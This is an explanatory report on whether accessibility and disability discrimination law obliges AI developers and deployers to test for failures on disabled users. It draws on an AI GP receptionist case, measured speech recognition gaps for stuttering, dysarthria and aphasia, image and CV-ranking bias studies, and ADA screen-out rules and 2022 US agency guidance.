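# Can accessibility law require AI developers to test for failures on disabled users?

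## What would a duty to test for failures on disabled users mean?

Disability discrimination law forbids employers, public bodies and businesses from putting disabled people at an unjustified disadvantage. Accessibility law requires certain buildings, services and technologies to be usable by disabled people. Legislatures wrote most of these rules before artificial intelligence (AI) systems answered telephones, ranked job applicants or transcribed speech. Such systems can work well for most people and badly for those who speak, move or use a computer in less common ways. The United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada differ on whether the law requires anyone to find these failures before release, and the answer also depends on what "a duty to test" means.

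### Interface accessibility and model performance

A GP surgery (a family doctors' practice) in South Yorkshire, England, put an AI receptionist called Emma on its phone line. According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, a woman whose speech was fragmented after a stroke tried several times to book an appointment but could not make the system understand her. She registered with another practice, and the surgery has since withdrawn Emma.

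Two separate things went wrong on those calls. The stroke had also affected the woman's right side, so she could hold the handset with only one hand and needed the speakerphone, but Emma asked her not to use it. This was a failure of interface accessibility, which is whether a disabled person can operate a product. Emma also failed to recognise her words. This was a failure of model performance, which is whether a system's outputs are correct for the person operating it. The two can interact, since speakerphone audio is harder to transcribe and this may be why Emma asked her not to use it, but fixing one problem does not fix the other.

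Many people with speech disabilities also have limited movement, so voice control suits them very well because it needs no buttons. But New America's *When Alexa Can't Understand You* explains that they often have slurred consonants and blended vowels, and that developers struggle to make devices recognise their speech.

Much of accessibility law concerns whether people can operate a system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *A Guide to Disability Rights Laws* (2009) describes an accessible information system as one that people can operate in several ways and that does not depend on a single sense or ability. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the technical standard for accessible websites and apps, have a similar focus. A telephone line with a text alternative would meet much of the Department's description even if its speech recognition failed on every slurred sentence.

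### Disparate failure, and who could find it

Healthwatch Rotherham, a local patients' watchdog, found that Emma performed poorly with regional accents and speech impediments. Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, replied that it had trained the system on many accents and dialects, that callers can ask for a person at any point, and that over 90% of patients find the service better than before. Both accounts may be true. Suppose 1,000 people ring a surgery to book an appointment, and 20 of them have slurred speech. If the system fails 50 of the other 980 and 15 of the 20, it works for 93.5% of all callers, but three in four of those with slurred speech cannot book.

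This is a disparate failure, meaning a higher rate of error, refusal or unusable output for one group of users than for others. Only a disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group, would reveal it. Researchers have measured such gaps in real speech recognisers, though their size depends on the system and on how severe the speech impairment is.

Ordinary operating figures can miss the failure. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) describes a patient in serious pain who could not get the system to understand her, was told to go to A&E (the hospital emergency department), and hung up. The surgery's reports counted that call as answered. Patients who change surgery in frustration also drop out of the complaints figures. The Doncaster findings mostly concern accents and older callers, but the figures would also miss the failure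 when a caller with slurred speech gives up.

One answer is that a good average score should not make up for a serious failure. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes that clinicians decide in advance which failures are critical, and that any one of them can block deployment whatever the overall score. In the paper's hypothetical case, a Somali-language system for following up surgical patients performs well on average but is not deployed because it misses a warning sign. Hussein presents the scheme as an untested proposal.

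Either the developer or the deployer of an AI system could do such testing. The developer is the company that builds the system or model, which the European Union's AI Act calls the "provider". The deployer is the employer, agency or business that uses the system on or for people. Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, names QuantumLoopAI as the builder of Emma, and the surgeries are its deployers. Responsibility is hard to assign to only one of them, because Healthwatch Doncaster found that the surgeries controlled much of what patients took to be "the system", such as how many times a caller must ask before reaching a person. Surgeries can also keep a bypass list of telephone numbers whose calls always go straight to staff. Hardly any patients knew of the list, and at some surgeries they could join it only by email or online form.

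Pre-deployment testing means running a system before people depend on it, with users (or recordings of users) like those it will serve, and counting how often it fails them. A product like Emma can be tested at two points, before the developer releases it and before each surgery switches it on. The developer can measure recognition of slurred speech once for all its customers. The surgery is better placed to find out whether its own patients get through, given its settings and staff. Healthwatch Doncaster's guide for surgeries partly covers both points. It tells them to consult patients and question the supplier before buying, and afterwards to count the callers who gave up. Almost nobody counts those callers now.

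### Who counts as a disabled user

The legal category "disabled users" is a poor one for testing because it groups people with different difficulties. Even among people whose speech is hard to recognise, the causes and patterns vary. Dysarthria, or slow or slurred speech, can result from cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis or a stroke, as Scientific American notes, while automated telephone menus can misunderstand people who stutter because the rhythm of their speech is broken. Some people do not speak at all, and others speak clearly but cannot remember a long list of spoken options.

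For *Experiences of Telephone Communication with Difficult to Understand Speech*, Dokovova, Rai and Fuzesi (2024) interviewed 14 people in the UK, aged 29 to 78, with conditions including Parkinson's disease, ataxia and dystonia. They concluded that what is accessible for one person might not be for another, and recommended that services offer several channels and make speech recognition optional. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common any problem is, but they do show that a single score for "disabled users" would combine very different experiences.

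Legal definitions of disability determine who may claim protection. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US statute on disability discrimination, protects people with a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as speaking or communicating. It also covers people with a record of such an impairment and people others regard as having one. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires an impairment to have a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities, and long-term generally means twelve months or more.

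A functional description starts from how a person sees, hears, speaks, moves or processes information. For example, *Speech in Diverse Abilities and Barriers*, a guide from W3C, the web's main standards body, describes people who stutter, pause, or pronounce words in unusual patterns, and puts little emphasis on diagnoses.

Selecting people by legal definition and selecting them by function give different results. Someone whose speech is slurred for three months after a stroke and then recovers may fall outside the British definition, but a telephone system will still misinterpret their speech. Someone with epilepsy may well be disabled in law and have no trouble with Emma. The two methods conflict more sharply over aids. A US court deciding whether a person is disabled must disregard the benefit of medication, hearing aids and assistive technology, whereas a tester needs to know whether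 the system works for that person with the speech device or screen reader switched on. A sound test would therefore recruit by function, and lawyers would then have to connect its results to the people the statute protects.

### The legal ideas

Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a race case in which an employer required school diplomas and test scores that had no proven connection to the job. Intent does not matter. Emma applies the same recogniser to every caller, and nobody set out to exclude people who have had strokes, so a disparate impact argument would depend on the system's effect and the reasons for using it. For disability in employment, the ADA also has a more specific rule against "screen-out", which means using tests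 or criteria that exclude disabled people, or tend to, without a job-related justification.

European law calls the similar idea indirect discrimination. Under section 19 of the Equality Act, a provision, criterion or practice is discriminatory if it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage, and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The organisation must prove this justification. Liberty, a British civil rights group, gives the example of a council that hands out consultation leaflets with no easy-read version for people with learning difficulties. In disability cases, people "share a characteristic" if they have the same disability, so a separate result for callers with dysarthria is more useful to a claimant than an average over all disabled callers.

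A reasonable accommodation, which Britain calls a reasonable adjustment, is a change that an organisation makes so that a disabled person can take part on equal terms. Under section 20 of the Equality Act, an organisation whose practice puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage, and may not charge the person for them. US employers must accommodate the known limitations of workers and applicants unless this would cause undue hardship. Because the limitations must be known, this duty is largely to respond to individuals. British service providers owe their duty to disabled people in general and must plan ahead, which gives them a reason to find out who will struggle, though the statute does not specify how.

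An adjustment can also leave the model unchanged. The RCSLT's *Position Statement on Automated Telephone Services* (2022), from Britain's professional body for speech and language therapists, suggests an opening prompt that lets callers with a communication disability skip the menus and speak to a person. That would have got the woman in South Yorkshire her appointment, but it would not have shown how often the recogniser fails.

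In the United States, the ADA covers employers with 15 or more employees, state and local government, and private businesses open to the public. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers programmes that federal agencies run or fund. Section 508 of the same Act requires federal agencies to ensure that the electronic and information technology they develop, buy, maintain or use is accessible.

### Four ways in which law leads to testing

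The law can lead AI developers to test in four ways. It can expressly require evaluation, make developers liable for results, require evidence from defendants that they would need testing to produce, or order testing as a remedy after a breach.

The plainest form is an express duty, where a statute or regulation requires someone to evaluate the system whether or not anyone has been harmed. The EU AI Act attaches testing duties to a list of high-risk uses. The Next Web points out that the list includes emergency patient triage, and that a phone line that only books appointments does not carry those duties. Rules about communication can resemble testing duties without requiring any testing. Since 2016 the NHS Accessible Information Standard has required English GP practices to identify, record and meet their patients' communication needs. A practice could do this for every patient it knows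 to need help without ever measuring how its telephone system performs.

Under liability for results, an organisation may have to pay if its system unlawfully disadvantages disabled people, so a prudent one tests for failures first. Testing itself is not required, and an organisation that never tested and harmed nobody has broken no rule of this kind. The incentive to test is limited because claims depend on people noticing the failure and pursuing it, and callers who hang up and go elsewhere seldom do. A test that finds a problem also creates a document that a claimant can use, so a cautious lawyer may conclude that not testing is safer.

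The same document can help a defendant. Surgeries often have a good reason to adopt an AI receptionist. At one surgery Healthwatch Doncaster spoke to, patients' top complaint every time had been not getting through on the telephone. Making it easier to get through is a legitimate aim, but to show that the means were proportionate, the surgery would want evidence of how many callers the system fails, which ones, and whether they reach a person quickly. Testing is voluntary here too, but a defendant without results has less evidence to put before the court.

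Finally, a court may order an organisation that has broken the law to test its system, or an agency may make testing a term of a settlement. Such a requirement can be as demanding as any statute, but it binds only the parties and usually comes after disabled people have encountered the failure.

### Four questions for comparing the regimes

Laws that look alike can differ a great deal in what they make anyone do, and four questions bring out the differences.

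- Who is bound? A duty on the surgery does not oblige QuantumLoopAI to do anything, except so far as surgeries insist on it when they buy.
- Does the duty apply before release? A right to an adjustment may help a caller only after a failed call.
- Does it reach model performance? A rule that Emma must accept speakerphone calls concerns the interface. A rule that it must recognise slurred speech about as reliably as other speech concerns the model.
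- Who sees the results? Figures that stay with the developer let it improve the product, but a surgery choosing between suppliers, a regulator or a patient with a claim can use them only if somebody has to hand them over.

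## How do AI systems fail disabled users, and how large are the gaps?

Researchers have found that speech recognisers, image classifiers and language models that rank job applicants work less well for disabled people. The largest gaps are in speech recognition. Speech recognisers are now nearly as accurate for people with mild speech impairments as for everyone else, but systems without special training still get about half the words wrong for people with severe impairments.

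### People who stutter

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. On general test recordings, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the best system's rate at around 2% for read speech and 5–12% for spontaneous speech.

In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2023) tested the company's speech recogniser on 91 people who stutter. Each participant made up and recorded about 120 voice assistant commands, and a speech-language pathologist graded their stuttering. The average word error rate was 4.8% for people with a mild stutter, 13.6% for those with a moderate stutter and 49.2% for those with a severe one. The study had no control group of fluent speakers, so the baseline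 is the roughly 5% that others had reported for consumer voice assistants.

Software can sometimes carry out a spoken command correctly even when the transcript contains a wrong word. When the researchers passed the transcripts to software that works out what the user wants, it picked the wrong action for only 18.4% of the severe group's commands. But when someone dictates a text message, every wrong word stays on the screen.

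The assistant also cut people off. Such systems need a rule for when the speaker has finished, and the threshold in Apple's model cut off 3% of utterances from the general population. For 41 participants with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off 23.8% of utterances on average, and more than half for seven of them. A higher threshold lowered the average to 2.5%, but raised the median wait after the speaker stopped from 0.45 to 2.2 seconds. Two further adjustments, which left the underlying recogniser in place, reduced the group's word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%.

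Recent systems still do worse on stuttered speech. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran 11 openly available speech recognisers on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. The best had a word error rate of 13.85% against the words the speakers intended, and the two worst exceeded 70%. These clips are harder to transcribe than Apple's short commands, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the gap has changed. The system that ranked first when the correct transcript included every repeated sound ranked fifth when the transcript left them out. Someone dictating a letter wants the repetitions removed, but a speech therapist wants them kept, so a tester has to decide which use the test is for.

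### People with dysarthria

For a long time, researchers had very little dysarthric (slurred or slow) speech to test on. Between 2008 and 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for repeatable tests held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois has since recorded more than 1,100 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS (a form of motor neurone disease), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke.

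The project runs public competitions on these recordings. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 17.82% on 50 speakers whom no competitor had heard. The winning team reduced this to 8.11% by fine-tuning a public model (training it further) on the project's recordings. About three quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's disease. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) gathered a wider range of speech patterns for its second competition, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2026.

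General-purpose systems have improved much less. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 recognisers and audio-language models on recordings from the project, without fine-tuning. The best had a word error rate of 13.4%, only one percentage point lower than a 2023 version of Whisper. Telling the models the speaker's diagnosis either made no difference or increased errors. Fine-tuning one of them cut its error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%. If a company builds a telephone service on a new model without fine-tuning it, the service will therefore probably still have most of the old gap.

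Averages over all dysarthric speakers also hide very large differences between them. In September 2025, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services, including products from OpenAI and Google, on 732 utterances by eight people. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes a company's entry to the project's second competition and breaks down the results for 124 speakers who were new to the model. The table shows both alongside the Apple study.

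| Test | Errors counted in | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Very severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lea and colleagues: Apple's recogniser, stuttering | words | 4.8% | 13.6% | 49.2% | – |
| Alsayegh and Masood: best of eight services, dysarthria | words | 0.9% | 17.7% | 51.8% | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues: public model as released | characters | 2.4% | 5.6% | 17.0% | 51.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: same model after fine-tuning | characters | 1.9% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 30.6% |

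The rows can't be compared with each other because "severe" means something different in each study. Lea's pathologist counted disfluencies, Alsayegh and Masood used labels that came with their recordings, and Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed them. Alsayegh and Masood also had only two mild and two moderate speakers. But in every row, the error rate rises steeply from left to right. Fine-tuning removed 41% of the errors for the speakers who were hardest to transcribe and 20% for the easiest, but it still left almost a third of the hardest speakers' characters wrong.

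Whether the gap has shrunk depends on how you measure it. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell threefold for dysarthric speech and fivefold for other speech, so the ratio between the two rates grew by about two thirds.

### People with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to express oneself in speech. People with aphasia tend to pause for a long time when speaking, and Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that these pauses can lead a speech recogniser to make up text. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short interview recordings through the recogniser Whisper, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group. They transcribed the recordings twice and checked by hand the passages that changed between runs and had no counterpart in the audio.

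Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 1.7% of the aphasia recordings and 1.2% of the others. The difference remained (1.8% against 1.1%) when the researchers matched the two groups on age, gender, education and other traits. They judged 38% of the inventions harmful. For example, after a speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller. Stretches without speech made up 41% of the aphasia recordings and 15% of the others, and Whisper was more likely to invent text when a recording had more of these stretches. The true rates are probably higher, since the method misses any invention that was the same in both transcripts.

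By December 2023 OpenAI had updated Whisper, and the researchers reran the 187 recordings on which it had invented text. It still invented text on twelve, nine of them from people with aphasia. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same 187, but this comparison favours them because the researchers had picked recordings on which Whisper failed.

Openly available versions of Whisper still have the underlying defect. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which one version produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass the defect on. These findings show that the cause persists, but they do not compare people with and without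 aphasia. The defect can be at least partly fixed. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version that produced no harmful inventions on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had flagged, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers also get worse transcripts. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) attributes this to commercial models that learn mostly from fluent, non-disabled speech.

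### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people use phone apps to identify objects, and their photographs are more often blurred, badly lit or poorly framed. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and is a component of many other image systems. Given a picture, each version had to pick the object's name from a list. The study compared results on two collections of images that blind people had taken through real apps with results on two standard collections gathered from the web.

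Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on the blind users' images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst, and picture quality explained only part of it. In video frames showing a single object, the models recognised 58.9% of everyday objects but 41.8% of objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%. Braille note-takers were among the objects they recognised worst.

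Giving a model five example pictures of an object narrowed the gap in some cases. CLIP dates from 2021, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is in newer chatbots that accept pictures. Their developers would have to measure it, but they could use the blind users' existing photographs.

### CVs that mention a disability

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to rank two versions of the same student's CV for a research job at a software company. One version was stronger by design because it had four extra items: a finalist place for a disability leadership award, a disability scholarship, a panel talk and membership of a disabled students' association. The researchers made six variants of this version, one for disability in general and five for particular conditions,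 and ran each comparison ten times.

GPT-4 put the stronger CV first in 15 of 60 trials. It did so five times out of ten each for blindness and for disability in general, twice each for depression and cerebral palsy, once for deafness and never for autism. Given two identical CVs, GPT-4 declared a tie in seven trials out of ten, so its rankings contained some noise, but far too little to explain these results.

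One of the four extra items was a diversity panel, and GPT-4's explanations often treated all four as diversity work that distracted from research. GPT-4 may therefore have penalised an interest in diversity as well as disability. But the panel appeared in every variant, so it cannot explain why the autism CV scored so much worse than the blindness CV. The explanations also contained clear errors. In one, GPT-4 wrote that the candidate with the autism items showed less leadership, although that CV listed an additional leadership award.

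The researchers then customised GPT-4 with instructions to avoid ableist bias and follow principles of disability justice. This version put the stronger CV first in 37 of 60 trials. For deafness, the count rose from one trial in ten to nine, but for depression it stayed at two in ten.

The study used one CV, one job advertisement and a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so its numbers do not describe current hiring tools. A developer or an employer could repeat the study with 60 rankings, in a day at most.

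### Why the gaps arise

Sparse training data is the most obvious cause. OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of audio, but very little impaired speech was available. Because fine-tuning succeeded, Moure and colleagues infer that the models lacked suitable examples rather than being unable to handle such speech. Massiceti and colleagues searched the image captions in three huge training sets and found that objects used by blind people appeared 16 to 17 times less often than everyday objects.

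Collecting more data of the usual kind does not fix this. Larger training sets made CLIP better at recognising both kinds of object, but the gap between them stayed roughly constant. The larger sets mostly repeated what was in the smaller ones.

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has described testing simulations of the software that guides automated vehicles through road junctions. She tried them with a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet, and the simulated vehicle drove into the friend. After the developers trained the models on more examples of wheelchair users at junctions, the vehicle still drove into her friend, and the models were more confident in their predictions. Most wheelchair users travel in the direction they face, so the added examples had strengthened a prediction that was wrong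 for this person. This is one anecdote without error rates, but it shows why the number of disabled people in a training set is a poor measure of how well the system will serve any one of them.

Fine-tuning still leaves many errors among the speakers who are hardest to recognize, partly because they differ so much from one another. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, the average error for individual speakers in the severe group ranged from 49% to 78%. For some people, the remedy may be to adapt the system to them using a few recordings of their own voice or pictures of their own objects.

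Cleaning the data can make the shortage worse. Developers commonly filter out training examples that look faulty, and long pauses or an object half out of the frame can look like faults. Some of the image sets used to train the CLIP versions had been filtered using CLIP to judge whether captions matched their pictures. If CLIP does not recognise a Braille note-taker, such a filter can discard a correctly labelled photograph of one. Cleaning test transcripts can also hide failures. According to The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*, that public ranking drops fillers such as "uh" before it scores a transcript. This makes the comparison between systems fairer, but it also leaves out of the score some of the errors that people with disfluent speech see on their screens.

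Developers also tune products for the average user. Apple chose its 3% cut-off rate based on how long most people are willing to wait for an answer. About 1% of people stutter. If all of them were cut off 23.8% of the time and everyone else 3%, the overall rate would be 3.2%, and a developer who tracked only the overall rate would see little sign of a problem.

Finally, a system can disadvantage disabled people without any mention of disability in its data. A hiring model that learned that applicants with unbroken work histories did well in the past would mark down someone who spent a year in treatment, because the employment gap acts as a proxy for the illness. Deleting every reference to disability from the CV would not prevent this. Glazko and colleagues kept the work history identical in both versions, so their test could not detect this effect. They note that it also did not account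 for the gaps in qualifications that many disabled jobseekers have because of systemic inequities.

### What an average hides, and what the tests leave out

An ordinary benchmark would have missed nearly all of these failures. The standard image collections for testing CLIP leave out the objects in question, so even a separate score for blind users would not have revealed the problem without new pictures. For Whisper, the word error rate counts an invented sentence about violence the same way as a few misheard words. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader can often recognize a misheard word but has no way to know that a fluent sentence was never spoken.

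Averages can be misleading even when everyone in the test is disabled. Nguyen and colleagues found that several changes with no effect on their overall score made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers. Testing on sentences from the training data also made the system look more accurate. For new speakers, its character error rate was 2.6% on those sentences and 6.4% on new ones.

The recording conditions also limit these findings. Alsayegh and Masood used head-mounted microphones and Lea's participants recorded themselves in quiet rooms, so neither result carries over directly to a patient ringing a surgery on a speakerphone. Error rates also do not show whether people can get things done. Nguyen and colleagues say nobody has tested whether their remaining errors are few enough for practical use. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues reviewed the research and surveyed 70 adults who stutter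 and speech-language pathologists in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026). They concluded that current evaluation methods are not systematically based on what users need.

The evidence is thinnest for chatbots and AI agents. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) compares voice-based options with a touch interface that runs on a language model. None of the studies described here counted how often a chatbot or agent fails blind, autistic or cognitively disabled people trying to complete a task.

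## Must an employer test a hiring tool on disabled applicants?

The ADA does not expressly require an employer to test a hiring tool on disabled people before using it. Title I, which covers employment, works mainly by making an employer liable if its tool rejects a disabled person who could do the job and the employer cannot justify the rejection. Title I's rule on how employers choose tests comes closer to requiring a check in advance.

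### The provisions on tests and selection criteria

Title I bars employers, employment agencies and unions from discriminating against a "qualified individual", meaning someone who can perform the essential functions of the job, with an accommodation if necessary. The U.S. Code's *§ 12112. Discrimination* lists seven forms of discrimination, and three of them apply directly to software that scores applicants.

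Paragraph (b)(3) is the broadest provision. It forbids "standards, criteria, or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect. It covers how an employer runs its hiring as well as the tests it uses, so it could apply to a rule that only the software's top 20 candidates get an interview.

The screen-out rule in paragraph (b)(6) bars an employer from using a qualification standard, employment test or other selection criterion that screens out a disabled person, or tends to, unless the employer shows that the criterion is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.

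Paragraph (b)(7) covers applicants whose disability impairs their sensory, manual or speaking skills. An employer must "select and administer" tests so that these applicants' results reflect the skill the test purports to measure, not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. For example, an employer may mark down slow typing when hiring a typist, but not when testing arithmetic. The paragraph does not mention cognitive or psychiatric disabilities, so an applicant with depression who gets an inaccurate score from a personality game would usually have to rely on (b)(3) and (b)(6).

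The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title I against private employers. Sections 1630.10 and 1630.11 of its *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act* repeat the screen-out and accuracy rules almost word for word. The EEOC's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, which interprets those regulations, explains that the screen-out rule covers unintentional exclusion. Under the appendix, a criterion unrelated to any essential function of the job cannot be consistent with business necessity, and even a related criterion may not exclude somebody who could meet it with a reasonable accommodation.

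The appendix also leaves out the main federal rules on validating employment tests. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer whose test has an adverse impact by race or sex must show evidence that the test is job-related. The guidelines do not apply to disability. The ADA puts a similar burden on an employer after someone brings a claim, but it has no equivalent technical standards for the evidence. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These are probably the Uniform Guidelines, and withdrawing them would not change the ADA's rules.

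### One rejected applicant is enough

In a race or sex case, claimants usually show disparate impact by comparing the pass rates of different groups. But the screen-out rule covers "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities". Illinois Lawyer Now's *ADA Disparate Impact Claims* (2024) concludes from this wording that a plaintiff can make an initial case without statistics, by showing that the criterion screened out that one person. The EEOC described the claim in similar terms in 2022.

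Suppose 400 people apply for a job and two of them have slurred speech. If the software rejects both, along with most of the other applicants, the results would not be strong statistical evidence that it treats people with slurred speech worse, but either of the two could still bring a claim.

In *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003), the Supreme Court accepted that the ADA allows disparate impact claims, citing (b)(3) and (b)(6). Joel Hernandez had to resign from a missile manufacturer after testing positive for cocaine. When he reapplied more than two years later, the company rejected him, citing its policy against rehiring people who had left for misconduct. The Court held that this neutral policy was a legitimate answer to a claim of intentional discrimination. Hernandez also argued that the policy fell more harshly on recovering addicts, but he raised that argument too late.

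A rejected job applicant could make the same mistake by alleging only intentional discrimination. That claim would probably fail, because software that scores everyone by the same method looks very much like a neutral policy. The applicant has to challenge the software's effect from the start.

Once the applicant has shown that the tool screened them out, the employer must prove as its defence that the criterion, "as used", is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under section 12113(a) it must also show that a reasonable accommodation would not have enabled the person to perform as required. Because the test applies to the criterion as used, a study showing that speech analysis predicts success in sales does not justify using it to choose accountants. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (September 2026), Burrows wrote that the question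 for a screening device under civil rights law has always been whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it published its AI guidance, was discussing the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but employers face much the same question about disability under (b)(6) and (b)(7).

### How a claim over a video interview would run

Suppose a company is hiring a payroll analyst. Applicants record answers to set questions, and software scores their problem-solving by analysing their speech. Managers look only at the top 20 applicants. One applicant has slow, slurred speech because of cerebral palsy. Her answers are good, but the software ranks her 85th. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) contains a similar example, and the EEOC's *Tips for Workers* describes an applicant who stutters.

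To bring a screen-out claim, she has to show that she could do the job, that her disability lowered her score, and that she lost the opportunity as a result. The second is probably the hardest to prove, because she has seen only a rejection email. The EEOC advised people in this position to ask what the tool measures and to request a reassessment. She must file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 if a state or local employment discrimination law also covers the employer. She can add a claim under (b)(7), because the test purported to measure problem-solving but her result reflected her speech.

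The company cannot defend itself by saying that somebody else built the software. Paragraph (b)(2) covers discrimination through contracts, and the EEOC's view was that an employer is in many cases responsible for a vendor's test. The company's more promising defence is the vendor's validation study, which shows that high scorers tend to be good at their jobs. But the EEOC warned that a test can be valid in general and wrong about a particular disabled person. Its example was a video game that may measure most people's memory accurately but that a blind person cannot play. Software that scores transcripts of speech may have the same problem. Apple's researchers found that a speech recogniser got about half the words wrong for people with a severe stutter, so their scores may reflect the recogniser's mistakes.

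The company might also argue that a payroll analyst has to explain figures to colleagues. It would then need to show that the software measures this ability and explain why she could not explain the figures in writing. An employer hiring a radio announcer would have a much better case, because clear speech may be an essential function of that job.

Next, the company will ask why she did not request another format. The EEOC wrote in its appendix on administering tests that an employer generally has to provide one only if it knows beforehand that the applicant has a disability that impairs the relevant skill. If she did ask and the company refused, she has a strong accommodation claim. It would not matter much if she asked only the vendor and the company never heard about it, since the EEOC considered the employer likely to be responsible then too. If she asked nobody, her accommodation claim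 is weak, and she is left with the claims about the test itself.

Whether she had any reason to ask depends on what the company told her. If the company only wrote "record your answers" in its invitation, she may have expected a person to listen to them. The appendix does allow for applicants who discover a problem late, such as someone with a visual impairment who finds that the question paper has too little contrast to read. But that person can see the problem as soon as the paper arrives, whereas our applicant cannot tell from the screen that software is scoring her speech.

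Before using the tool, the company, or preferably the vendor, could have asked people with different speech impairments to read the same scripted answers as other speakers. If the same words had scored much lower in slurred speech, the company would have known that the tool was measuring the wrong thing. It could then have turned off the speech analysis, had people check the transcripts, or offered every applicant a written version. If the scores had matched, the company would have some evidence that her answers, not her speech, put her in 85th place.

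Such evidence would help the company but would not be conclusive. The EEOC noted that a tool may screen out one disabled person even if others with disabilities score well. It made the same point about tools advertised as "bias-free", which vendors have usually checked by comparing average results for groups defined by race or sex.

The company could not easily have run this check on its own applicants. Under subsection (d)(2), an employer may not ask applicants before a job offer whether they have a disability or how severe it is. The EEOC observed that an employer trying a tool on its staff generally cannot know who is disabled. An employer can compare pass rates for men and women from its ordinary records, but to learn how a tool handles slurred speech, it needs volunteers or existing recordings. A vendor with hundreds of customers can collect those more easily.

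### What the federal agencies advised in 2022

In May 2022 the EEOC and the Justice Department, which enforces the ADA against state and local government employers, both published guidance on hiring software. The Justice Department's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, the more demanding of the two, advises employers to examine hiring technologies "before use, and regularly when in use" to see whether they screen out people who could do the job. It says employers choosing a tool to assess skills "must" evaluate whether it unlawfully screens out disabled people. It warns that a transport agency that has made its tool fair to blind applicants may still break the law if the tool discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

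To support that "must", the Department cited the ADA's general ban on discrimination and its rules on contracts, accommodation and screen-out. None of these provisions mentions evaluation, so the Department inferred a duty to check from a duty not to discriminate. The inference is sensible, but the document ends with a notice that it is not legally binding.

The EEOC was more cautious. It suggested questions that an employer "may want" to ask a vendor, such as whether the interface is accessible and whether the vendor tried to find out if the algorithm disadvantages disabled people. It called user testing a "promising practice", but put more weight on telling applicants what the tool measures, how it does so, and which disabilities might lower the score. It also recommended tools that measure a necessary ability directly. For example, an employer hiring someone to write reports would assess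 the applicant's writing rather than how closely their personality resembles that of its current report writers.

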